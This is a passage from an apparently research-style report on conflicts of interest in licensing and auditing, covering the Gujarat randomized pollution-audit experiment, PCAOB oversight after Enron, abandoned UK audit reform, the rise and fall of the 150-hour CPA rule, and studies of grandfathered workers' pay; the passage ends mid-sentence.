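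*Do Rating Agencies Benefit* reports that after Moody's and Fitch recalibrated their ratings of American local governments in 2010, the agencies' clients received better ratings and borrowed more cheaply, while both agencies collected larger fees and gained market share. Local governments seldom default, so the new ratings may well have been more accurate than the old ones. But an agency that can earn more by raising its ratings is tempted to raise them whether or not the higher ratings are accurate.

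### A board to assign the raters

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. It would have created a board, with investors in the majority, to choose which agency first rated each new structured bond (a bond backed by a pool of mortgages or other loans). The issuer would still have paid for that first rating but could not have shopped around for a generous agency to give it. The issuer could also have bought further ratings from any agency it chose.

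The House of Representatives had not passed anything similar, and negotiators from the two chambers replaced the board with a study. The SEC requested public comment in May 2011 and reported to Congress in December 2012, according to its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. The report recommended a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC never proposed a rule to create the board.

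Opponents of the board had some serious arguments. An agency that is assigned work has less reason to improve its methods unless the board rewards accuracy, and the board cannot judge accuracy quickly when bonds take years to default. Investors might also treat an officially assigned rating as a government guarantee. But Congress could have tried the board on a small share of new bonds and measured the result. The board's supporters had no experimental results to cite in 2010, although an experiment was under way in western India.

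### 473 plants in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states, decided that government inspectors were failing to control pollution. It ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit an environmental audit each year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, which was a private firm for most of the plants in a later study.

The court tried to keep auditors honest. Every audit team needed members with degrees in relevant sciences and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The state's Pollution Control Board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors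 cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

The Board agreed to test a different arrangement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's largest cities, during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before.

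The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to recheck a random 20 per cent of readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
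- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same engineers also rechecked some of the plants that hired their own auditors. These auditors did not know that anyone might check their work.

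| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that rechecks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of particle readings were over the limit, while the rechecks found 59 per cent. Some auditors also failed to identify very clean plants, apparently because writing down a number slightly under the limit cost less than climbing up to measure.

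The most informative result comes from the 15 of 34 audit firms that worked under both systems at once in 2010. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant they were assigned to than at one that had hired them. They evidently knew how to measure pollution and did it when the terms changed. A stricter entry examination would not have helped much, although most of the professions described so far spent far more effort on examinations than on who paid.

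Plants responded by polluting less. An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the cut in emissions at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

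The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because they faced the greatest risk of punishment. The Board threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases where Board inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than half. Accurate audits were therefore useful in Gujarat because the regulator was willing to punish the worst offenders.

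The estimate of 0.21 depends partly on a few very dirty plants that had hired their own auditors. It fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest one per cent of readings. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimated the gross cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

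The experiment tested the four changes together, so its results do not show how much each one contributed. The pay for accuracy probably had some effect of its own, because reported pollution jumped at the assigned plants exactly when that pay began. Each year about three in ten plants filed no report, but the main findings on false reports held after the researchers adjusted for this.

### What survived of the reform

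The Board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but the High Court had created the old one and had to approve any change. 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, reports in its follow-up, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), that the court's approval took until 2015. The change took three years even though industry, auditors and regulators had all agreed years earlier that the old audits were unreliable.

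Since early 2015 the Board's software has assigned auditors at random, so neither officials nor plants can choose them. A Board notice of April 2020, reproduced in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020), confirms that random assignment was still in use for the 2020–21 audits. The Board also fixed the fee, so plants can no longer bargain over the price. Sources differ on how the fee is paid: a grant report on Grantome describes central payment, while J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed cost.

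The on-site rechecks stopped. The Board approved them in 2012, but in 2019 its officials were still reading through the audit reports themselves. No official gave 3ie a reason, but 3ie suggests that the Board lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors had influence. Assignment cost almost nothing to run once the programmers had finished, whereas every recheck required sending engineers to a factory.

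Duflo and colleagues had argued that the parts of the package supported each other, because a plant can still offer an assigned auditor a bribe if nobody checks the auditor's work. With rechecks omitted, nobody can tell whether auditors in Gujarat still report as truthfully as they did in 2010.

Other states admired the scheme but largely did not copy it. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) ordered that it would pick auditors at random and pay them itself, from a fee of 25,000 rupees for larger plants. According to 3ie, however, neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh had changed its system by 2019. Both still let companies certify their own compliance in an annual statement. Neither state had a body of private auditors to assign, so each would have had to create the occupation before adopting a reform that had cost little in Gujarat.

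The national Environment Audit Rules followed in 2025. They allow only registered auditors to carry out these audits, so registration is a licence in the terms used here. The rules assign auditors at random (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). Auditors can qualify by examination or by a review of their qualifications and experience, so the certifying agency may admit established practitioners without testing them.

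The new rules also forbid auditors to have relationships with the industries they audit. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest payment creates, and leave fees to later government guidelines. India has therefore adopted one of the experiment's four changes nationally, and its government can still decide on payment before the first auditors' fees become customary.

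### The case for client-pays

Supporters of the issuer-pays system argue first that it lets an agency publish its ratings to everyone, so a retired teacher can see the same grade as a bank. When investors pay, the agency has to keep its ratings from non-subscribers, as the marine underwriters did with their Green Book. It also earns less as its ratings leak, so it may not be able to afford to cover small or obscure bonds.

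A second argument relies on reputation. An agency that rates its clients too generously should lose investors' trust, and then issuers will stop paying it. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that, even under Gujarat's old system, auditors known for accuracy could charge higher prices. They expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large firms, such as credit rating, because each firm has more to lose, but they add that recent American history suggests it does not work reliably without oversight. An analyst may receive a bonus years before the bond defaults, and a client who wants a bad loan to look good will not want an honest agency.

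The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues in *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) that issuer-pays gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than investor-pays or government ratings would. It points out that even among mortgage bonds in the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. That is true, but it is a low standard. Investors who bought only AAA bonds needed the grade itself to be right, and an agency can rank bonds in the correct order while still giving its top grade to thousands that fail.

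The investor-pays model also creates conflicts of interest. Many banks and insurers must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings but want the higher yields of risky bonds, so they benefit when a risky bond gets a high rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, which built its business on charging investors, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. If this finding is right, part of the problem comes from regulations that reward high ratings, whoever pays for them. Dodd-Frank addressed that part directly by requiring ratings to be removed from federal rules.

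This weakens the case for returning to the pre-1970 arrangement, but not the case for assignment, in which neither the issuer nor the investor picks the agency. Under assignment, issuers can still pay and everyone can still read the ratings for free. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on one agency, whose team monitoring existing ratings of complex mortgage investments judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The agency apparently had the skill to be more accurate, much like the Gujarat auditors who worked under both systems.

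Assigning rating agencies well would be harder than assigning pollution auditors. In Gujarat an engineer could recheck a chimney within a fortnight, and the auditor's pay could depend on the result. Nobody can check a ten-year bond's rating against the bond's performance until much of its life has passed, although a board could ask a second agency to rate a random sample of bonds and then investigate large differences. Learning a complicated client's affairs also takes time, and an agency that expects to lose the client next year has little reason to make the effort. For work of that kind, such as financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an assessor for several years at a time.

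## Which early rules of auditing gave way, 2002 to 2026

Company auditing is an unusually good test of whether a profession's founding rules can be undone. In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after overstating its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Within eight months of the bankruptcy, Congress ended most of the American profession's power to regulate itself in audits of listed companies. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors, as they did in 1933.

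### Self-regulation before Enron

Accountants had survived earlier scandals by writing new rules for themselves. In 1938 it emerged that $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by the drug company McKesson & Robbins did not exist. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the American Institute of Accountants responded in 1939 with the first auditing standard, which recommended that auditors be present when clients count their stock. The Institute kept writing auditing standards for six decades. After several well-known companies went bankrupt in the 1970s, it added a quality review of member firms every three years.

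The reviewers were usually other accounting firms. Deloitte & Touche carried out the last review of Andersen and gave it a clean report, which Andersen published a few weeks after Enron's bankruptcy.

Enron alone might have led to another concession of this kind. In April 2002 the House of Representatives passed a fairly mild bill, and it was unclear whether a stronger one would pass the Senate. In June the telecommunications company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted that it had misreported $3.8 billion of expenses. Three weeks later the Senate passed the stronger bill with no votes against it. If WorldCom had not made its admission until the autumn, the profession might well have kept more of its powers.

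### What Congress took away

The U.S. Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body whose members the SEC appoints. A firm must register with the board before it can audit a listed company, so registration is a licence as this report uses the term. The board sets auditing standards and inspects registered firms, every year if they have more than 100 listed clients and at least once every three years otherwise. It can also suspend a firm, revoke its registration or fine it. For deliberate, reckless or repeatedly negligent misconduct, the 2002 Act allowed fines of up to $15 million for a firm and $750,000 for an individual.

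Congress also limited accountants' influence over the PCAOB. Under the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* as it now stands, exactly two of the board's five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of those two is the chair, they must have been out of practice for at least five years. New York had done the opposite in 1896, when it reserved every seat on its examining board after 1897 for certified accountants. The PCAOB's two accountants can explain how an audit works, but the other three members can outvote them.

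The Act also barred auditors from selling eight kinds of service to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuation, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors can still sell these clients tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it in advance. The SEC had proposed much of this reform in 2000, including tight limits on consulting, but most of the largest firms fought the plan and the SEC settled for weaker rules, which included disclosure of fees. So when Enron collapsed, Congress had a proposal to work from, and the public could find out how much Andersen had earned from consulting.

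The firms kept some protection. Inspectors' criticism of a firm's quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problem to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives the firm a good reason to act quickly, but investors may never learn about the problem.

The profession's own rules also lasted much longer than its power to write them. The Act directed the board to start, where necessary, with standards that professional accounting groups had proposed, and in April 2003 the board adopted the Institute's standards on an interim basis. OSHA had done much the same with the hygienists' exposure limits in 1971, and like OSHA, the board took a long time to replace what it had adopted in bulk. The Institute's quality-control standards were still in force in early December 2026. The SEC gave final approval to the board's replacement on 2 November, and it takes effect on 15 December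 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

### What Congress left in place

Before 2002, a company's executives often chose the auditor who would check their figures. Sarbanes-Oxley gave that job to the audit committee, a group of directors who may not take consulting fees from the company or have other close ties to it. The committee also sets the auditor's fee and settles disagreements between the auditor and the executives. This is an improvement, since a finance director can no longer simply dismiss a difficult auditor. But the company still pays the auditor, and the committee's members, as directors of the company, may also prefer to avoid bad news about its accounts.

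The Act funds the PCAOB by charging listed companies a fee in proportion to their market value. Congress could have gone further and charged a larger fee to pay for the audits themselves, with the board assigning the auditors. Assigning them would have been difficult, because a multinational bank needs an auditor with specialist staff in dozens of countries, and few firms have them.

Gujarat still assigns auditors at random but has stopped rechecking their work. The American reform is almost the reverse, because the PCAOB rechecks auditors' work but companies choose the auditors.

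Congress was also cautious about limiting how long an auditor could keep a client. The Act required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years, but only ordered a study of whether companies should have to change audit firms. The PCAOB raised the idea of requiring companies to change firms again in 2011. In 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies from any such rule, and in 2013 the House voted to forbid one for any company. The PCAOB then dropped the idea.

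### What inspections have found

PCAOB inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board's staff reported that the evidence fell short in 34 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2021, 40 per cent in 2022, 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The rate was lower at the four largest American firms, at 20 per cent in 2024.

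Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so these figures do not estimate how many audits are bad overall. The rate for all firms also depends on how many small firms inspectors visit that year. A deficiency means the auditor had not done enough work to justify the opinion, but the company's accounts may still have been correct. The figures cannot show whether auditing has improved since 2002, because nobody inspected audits in the same way before then.

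A firm can also improve its inspection results without improving its audits overall. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from current and former board employees, and then reworked some of the files. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

Even so, a rate of 39 per cent is hard to reconcile with the clean reports that large firms used to give each other. Outside inspectors evidently look harder for faults, or are more willing to report them.

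### The attempt to abolish the board

The Act provides that the PCAOB will exist until Congress dissolves it. In May 2025 the House voted to dissolve it and transfer its work to the SEC, in a tax and spending bill. Republicans were using a procedure that lets budget measures pass the Senate by a simple majority. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the PCAOB provision did not qualify, and the Senate dropped it.

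Supporters of the plan argued that the SEC already oversaw the board and could do its work without a separate organisation. Opponents worried that the SEC would lose experienced inspectors and have to rebuild the inspection programme. Neither side proposed returning inspections to the accounting profession, so the end of self-regulation looks more likely to last than the board.

The SEC can reshape the board without abolishing it. The original Act let the SEC remove members only for good cause, but in 2010 the Supreme Court held this protection unconstitutional. In July 2025 the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's chairman. The board has since reorganised under new leadership, though it kept its legal powers through 2026. Cohn (2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*) reported in August that the board planned to close the office that represented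 investors' interests. By October it had revised its plans for new standards after inviting public comment on them for the first time (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). In November it created five enforcement units, including one for the global accounting networks and one named "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

### Britain's missing regulator

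Britain planned a similar reform but did not complete it. Carillion, a construction company with many government contracts, collapsed in January 2018. KPMG had audited it for 19 years. Four major reviews of auditing followed in 2018 and 2019, as Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform* recounts. Sir John Kingman, who led the first, concluded that the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), was not fit for purpose, partly because it lacked clear legal authority and enough independence. He wanted a new regulator with statutory powers "as soon as possible", according to Linklaters' *ARGA delayed again*.

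The replacement was to be called the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. The Conservative government shelved the bill in November 2023, and the Labour government revived it the following year. In January 2026 Labour abandoned it to "avoid significant new costs to firms", as City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to 'avoid' costs on firms* reported. The minister responsible, Blair McDougall, also argued that parliamentary time was short and audits had already improved. AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform* points out that by then the promised reform included only a fraction of what the reviews had proposed.

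Accountants were not the main obstacle. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales offered to help the government give the regulator its missing powers, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons audit reform bill*. McDougall still promised to put the FRC on a proper statutory footing when Parliament had time. Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026) quotes the FRC welcoming this promise.

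McDougall had some reason to say that a new regulator was less urgent. Without a new law, the FRC had persuaded the four largest firms to separate their audit practices from the rest of their business. Britain also kept a European Union rule that makes listed companies invite bids for their audit at least every ten years and change firms after twenty, which limits their choice of auditor more strictly than Congress would accept.

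But the British delay also shows how much timing matters. Enron and WorldCom collapsed within about seven months of each other, and Congress acted while both were in the news. Britain's reviewers produced careful proposals over two years, and by the time ministers had a bill, they had other priorities. Pierson's point about reform applies here, because companies would have borne the costs immediately, while the benefit would have been preventing future failures.

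### The rise and fall of the 150-hour rule

American accountants reversed one of their entry rules without any such scandal. In 1983 Florida became the first state to require 150 semester hours of college study for a CPA licence instead of the usual 120, which added about a year. Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, explains that the rule spread after Congress began to question auditors about company failures in the 1980s. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wanted to show that it could raise standards itself. In 1988, 84 per cent of its voting members supported the requirement for people who joined from 2000 onwards. The vote was a clear example of ratcheting, because the voters were already members and none of them had to go back to college.

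By 2016 all 54 American licensing jurisdictions, which include the District of Columbia and several territories, had adopted the rule. The extra study did not have to be in accounting. In Oklahoma, four-year universities that could not award master's degrees lobbied against a bill that required graduate courses, and it passed only after legislators allowed other advanced courses to count. So a candidate could meet the requirement with a second undergraduate major.

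Barrios tested whether the rule had produced better accountants. States adopted it in different years, so he could compare universities in states that had just adopted it with those in states that had not. The number of first-time CPA examination candidates fell by about 15 per cent under the rule. It had risen by 21 per cent in the year before the rule took effect, presumably because students hurried to avoid it. Some of the later fall may reflect that rush, but numbers were still down three years afterwards.

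The rule discouraged strong candidates as well as weak ones. The number who passed all four parts of the examination at one sitting fell by 10 per cent, and the number who failed all four fell by 14 per cent. The difference between these two falls is small enough to be due to chance. Losing the weakest candidates did little for the public, since the examination would have kept most of them out anyway.

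Barrios then collected the online résumés of 17,592 CPAs in 11 states and matched people of the same sex who had started work in the same year. Those who had trained under the rule were not promoted or made partner any faster and did not stay in public accounting any longer. Their job descriptions were no easier to read. CPAs with master's degrees did rise faster, which suggests that the résumés could be used to detect differences in ability.

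However, promotion is an imperfect measure of an auditor's quality. Firms promote people from the staff they have, so even if the rule had improved a whole year's recruits, those recruits might not have risen faster. Barrios partly answers this by counting moves to more senior jobs at other firms as promotions. He also cautions that the rule may have had benefits he could not measure. But he found no sign of the better recruits or longer stays that the AICPA had promised.

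*Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (2023) found that the decline in entry was 13 per cent greater among minority candidates than among others. Data on parental income and financial aid suggested that the expense of the extra year was one reason.

### How the states changed course

The reversal began when Ohio's governor signed a law on 9 January 2025 that created other routes to a licence, according to Accounting Today's *States move beyond the 150-hour rule*. Virginia soon followed. The usual new route requires a bachelor's degree, two years of work experience and the same examination. Candidates can still choose 150 hours of study and one year of experience.

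| Date | States that had changed the rule |
| --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 1 |
| May 2025 | 14 |
| Spring 2026 | 38 |
| June 2026 | All but a few |

The May 2025 count comes from the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA, 2025), which was then revising its model law with the AICPA to include the new route. The spring 2026 figure is from CFO Brew's *RIP 150-hour rule*. At the end of June, *States overhaul 150-hour rule* (Hagy, 2026) reported that only a few states had yet to make changes. Missouri's governor signed a similar law in July (Hagy's *Missouri signs CPA pathway bills into law*, 2026), and the mayor of Washington, D.C., signed one in August, subject to review by Congress (Hagy's *D.C. mayor signs pathways bill*). Florida, where the rule began, ended its 2026 legislative session without passing a bill.

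The 150-hour rule took 33 years to reach every jurisdiction, but in about 18 months most states stopped making it the only route to a CPA licence. Coordination probably helped both times. CPAs often work across state lines, so a state that relaxes its requirements alone risks having other states refuse to recognise its accountants. That risk fell for the remaining states once the model law had changed and many others had relaxed their requirements.

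The profession's interests had also changed. Existing CPAs benefit when few people hold the title, but the partners who run accounting firms also have to hire newcomers, and by 2025 they could not find enough of them. The shortage was hurting some of the most influential people in the profession, so this case is an important exception to the expectation that members will defend the requirements they had to meet.

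The new route is easier to afford because candidates earn a salary during the extra year instead of paying for classes. But they also depend on an employer for longer, and finding a willing employer was the main barrier for the first Black CPAs. Discrimination is less open now, but states that replace study with experience give firms more influence over who qualifies.

### Which rules moved

| Rule | Began | Changed | Shock | Years before change |
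| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The profession writes standards for listed-company audits | 1939 | 2002 | Enron and WorldCom | 63 |
| Accounting firms review each other's work for listed clients | 1977 | 2002 | Enron and WorldCom | 25 |
| A CPA needs 150 hours of study | 1983, in Florida | 2025, in Ohio | Shortage of recruits | 42 |
| Listed companies choose and pay their auditors | Federal law from 1933 | Audit committees took over the choice in 2002 | Enron and WorldCom | Still in force after 93 |

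Congress could move standard-setting and inspections to a new board without changing the contracts between auditors and their clients. The profession objected, but it had lost most of its allies because of the scandals. The states could relax the study requirement because accounting firms wanted more recruits and nobody had to give up a licence.

Changing who selects and pays the auditor would be harder, because companies like to choose their auditors and audit firms like to keep their clients. Investors might gain from a different arrangement, but each has only a small stake in any one audit. After Enron, Congress had its best opportunity in seventy years to make that change, but it chose to supervise the existing arrangement instead.

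## What statistical studies find about exempted practitioners

Historical records seldom show whether exempted practitioners earned more than the people who came after them, or whether they did worse work. Economists have turned to census data, which cover many occupations at once. These data show a good deal about pay, but much less about the quality of work.

### What exempted workers earn

Han and Kleiner (2018), in *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering on Labor Market*, studied 13 occupations that every American state now licenses, including accountants, architects, doctors, nurses, teachers and barbers. They used census and survey records of almost two million full-time workers from 1940 to 2015.

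Han and Kleiner compared states that changed their laws at different times, as Barrios did in his study of the 150-hour rule. They also adjusted for schooling, experience, sex, race and marital status.

Exempted workers earned an estimated 4 to 6 per cent more than unlicensed workers in the same occupations. The gain was about 3 per cent in the first three years after a licensing law passed and about 10 per cent after forty years. Part of that growth may reflect which workers remained, since anyone still working after forty years must have started young, and low earners had plenty of time to leave.

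Han and Kleiner also compared exempted workers with later entrants, using data from 2001 to 2015. The later entrants earned 8.2 per cent more, but their additional schooling and other recorded differences predicted a gap of 10.8 per cent. The exempted workers were therefore paid 2.6 percentage points more than their recorded traits would predict.

Han and Kleiner call those 2.6 points a potential rent, meaning extra income a worker gets because the law keeps competitors out. The points could also reflect skills a survey does not record. A nurse who learned on the ward may be better at her job than her two years of college suggest.

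### Guessing who was exempt

Census data do not show whether a worker skipped an examination, so Han and Kleiner inferred it from expected tenure, the number of years the worker had probably spent in the occupation. In their example, an occupational therapist has ten years of experience in a state that introduced licences five years after she started. They count her as exempt because she was probably already working when the law took effect.

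But she may have spent her first six years teaching and then passed the new therapists' examination. Or she may have already been in practice and taken the examination anyway, as Joseph Hardcastle did in New York in 1896. Either way, she would be counted in the exempted group despite having been examined. If such errors were random, they would make the two groups look more alike than they are, and the true difference in pay would be larger than the measured one. The errors are probably not random, since people who change careers tend to differ from people who don't.

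The method also guarantees that the exempted workers are older than the rest. The estimated pay gap between them and later entrants therefore depends heavily on how well Han and Kleiner adjusted for experience, which they measured roughly as years since leaving school.

| Average | Exempted workers | Later entrants | Unlicensed workers, before the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of schooling | 14.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
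| Years since leaving school | 33.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Hourly pay (2014 dollars) | $26.19 | $35.96 | $16.23 |
| Workers in the data | 54,666 | 1,937,737 | 4,639 |

The unlicensed group is very small. About 71 per cent are registered nurses, another quarter are practical nurses and occupational therapists, and about 2 per cent are accountants. The group includes no doctors or lawyers, because every state already licensed them when the data begin. The estimate of 4 to 6 per cent therefore comes mostly from nurses and therapists, and it may not hold for auditors or surveyors.

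Results for individual occupations vary widely. Han and Kleiner compared all licensed workers, exempt or not, with people in related jobs that no state licensed. Licensed accountants earned about 7 per cent more, but licensed teachers earned about 13 per cent less and licensed architects about 17 per cent less. Han and Kleiner suggest that licensing does little to limit the supply of architects because fewer than half of architects obtain a licence.

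The findings on exempted workers' pay have held up better than those on hours. The published article, *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering on Wage Determination* (Han and Kleiner 2021), covers fifteen occupations and puts exempted workers' pay gain at almost 5 per cent. An earlier draft (Han and Kleiner 2016) reported that people worked longer hours the longer their state had licensed their occupation. The 2018 draft reported slightly shorter hours and noted that trends in hours had differed between states before the laws passed, which undermines the comparison.

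### How ratcheting raises pay

Licensing seems to raise pay slowly. Among the seven occupations that some states licensed only after 1940, Han and Kleiner found a pay gain of about 5 per cent between four and ten years after the law, and almost 20 per cent after a century. Exempted workers with less schooling gradually retire, which raises average pay. Members also have time to organise and keep raising the entry requirements.

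American doctors are the classic example of this ratcheting. After the Flexner Report of 1910 on medical education, the American Medical Association pushed for harder admission, longer training and fewer places in medical schools. Doctors already in practice did not have to meet the new requirements. Han and Kleiner cite a 1945 book by Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets, which found that doctors' pay had risen 17 per cent more than that of dentists, who had not tightened their entry rules much. Physical therapists required a bachelor's degree in the 1990s and a doctorate by about 2018. Accountants also raised their requirements with the 150-hour rule, though most states have now relaxed it.

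Stricter requirements may also produce better practitioners, so rising pay does not prove that members were overcharging the public. But the timing of licensing laws suggests that incumbents' interests matter. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) found that a state was more likely to regulate an occupation once its practitioners had formed a state association. Among occupations regulated before 1940, requirements came earlier where there were more practitioners and where they probably faced more competition. The paper concludes that both public and private interests helped licensing to spread. The Cato Institute's brief on the research adds that legislatures rarely repeal licensing rules, even when new technology has weakened the original reasons for them.

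### A study that found no gain

The sociologist Beth Redbird reached a very different result in 2017. *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages, but does increase access* summarises her study of more than 4.5 million workers in about 500 occupations over 30 years. She compared, for example, licensed hairdressers in one state with unlicensed hairdressers in another in the same year. Licensing changed the typical weekly wage by −0.19 to −1.23 per cent, which is close to nothing, and wages had not risen even twenty years after a law passed.

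Redbird also found that the number of workers in an occupation grew by more than 7 per cent after licensing, and that the shares of women and Black workers increased. She argues that unlicensed occupations have barriers too, since employers hire people they know or who resemble them, and that a licence gives outsiders a published route into the work and a way to prove their competence. This may be true of many licences, but the experience requirement for CPAs kept many Black candidates out of the profession.

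Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons (2018) criticised Redbird's study on several grounds in *A Response to "New Closed Shop"*, where Kleiner was also defending his own findings. They calculated that her data contained fewer than ten workers for each combination of state, year and occupation. So few workers would make an estimate for florists in one state in one year worthless, but the errors in such estimates should largely cancel out in an average over millions of workers.

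Their objection about who counts as licensed is stronger. Redbird's data record whether a state licenses an occupation, not whether a particular worker holds the licence. Most engineers, for example, can work without one. If unlicensed engineers count as licensed, any effect on pay will look smaller than it is. But Han and Kleiner acknowledge that their own data have the same defect, so the defect cannot explain much of the difference between the two studies.

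The choice of occupations probably explains more. Han and Kleiner studied 13 large occupations, most of which require long training. Redbird averaged across hundreds, including many that require little, such as manicurist and notary. A licence that takes a weekend to obtain keeps few people out and should have little effect on pay. Redbird also excluded self-employed workers, because her survey did not record their wages, whereas Han and Kleiner counted business profits as earnings. Many dentists and doctors work for themselves, and dentistry and medicine are among the occupations where licensing restricts entry most.

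The length of time studied matters less than it might seem. Han and Kleiner's largest gains came after several decades, but they also found a gain of about 7 per cent after 11 to 20 years in the seven occupations that states licensed during their study. Redbird followed wages for about twenty years, which covers that period.

The two results are compatible if demanding licences raise pay and most other licences do not. *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing* (Bae, Kleiner and colleagues, 2025) found a pay advantage for licensed workers overall, which grew slightly between 1983 and 2019. A risk profession with a hard examination and a legal monopoly would probably resemble the occupations Han and Kleiner studied more than the average occupation in Redbird's study.

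### Do examined practitioners do better work?

Higher pay would be easier to justify if licensing improved the work. According to the Mercatus Center's *Changes in Occupational Licensing Burdens across States*, economists on the left and right broadly agree that licensing has little or no effect on quality or public safety, though the Center favours free markets and may overstate the agreement. Barrios's finding that an extra year of college did not produce noticeably better accountants is consistent with that view. Kleiner and Soltas (2019) allowed for the possibility that licensing makes workers better, and still estimated that it reduced the combined benefit workers and customers get from an occupation by about 12 per cent.

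American medicine allows a more direct comparison between exempted practitioners and others. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialists in adult medicine, issued lifetime certificates before 1990. Certificates issued since then expire after a fixed period, so newer doctors have to recertify, but doctors with the older certificates are exempt.

Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, reported that few exempted doctors, and relatively few leaders of the field, chose to recertify. They found no strong evidence that patients did better with certified or recertified doctors. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* likewise found no tangible evidence that the exempted doctors gave worse care. It cites an analysis of 33 studies of recertification, of which 16 linked it to better results, 14 found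 no link and three linked it to worse results, but the studies were too weak to settle the question. One study in veterans' hospitals found no difference in care between doctors with lifetime certificates and those with temporary ones.

This is only partly reassuring about founding cohorts. The exempted doctors had all passed the original examination, while many of New York's first certified accountants had never passed one. Doctors' results are also easier to measure than auditors', because a hospital can count deaths and avoidable admissions within months.

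### When an exemption is worth granting

An exemption can be good policy even if newcomers are more competent than the people it exempts. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell 2008) makes this argument with a model that Shavell first circulated in 2007. The paper's main example is pollution equipment, but it also lists professional licensing among the areas where legislatures grant exemptions.

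The model has two periods. In the first, a firm buys a safety device without knowing exactly how much harm an accident would do. By the second, everyone knows the harm, and a better device may be worth buying. A new firm has to buy a device anyway, so it should buy the one that best suits the known harm. An existing firm already has some protection, so by replacing its device it gains only the extra protection the new one provides.

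Suppose the old device leaves a 7 per cent chance of an accident that would cost $700,000. A new device costs $20,000 and cuts the chance to 5 per cent.

- Keeping the old device costs 0.07 × $700,000 = $49,000 in expected harm.
- Replacing it costs $20,000 + 0.05 × $700,000 = $55,000.

Society is better off if the existing firm keeps its old device. In general, an exemption is efficient when

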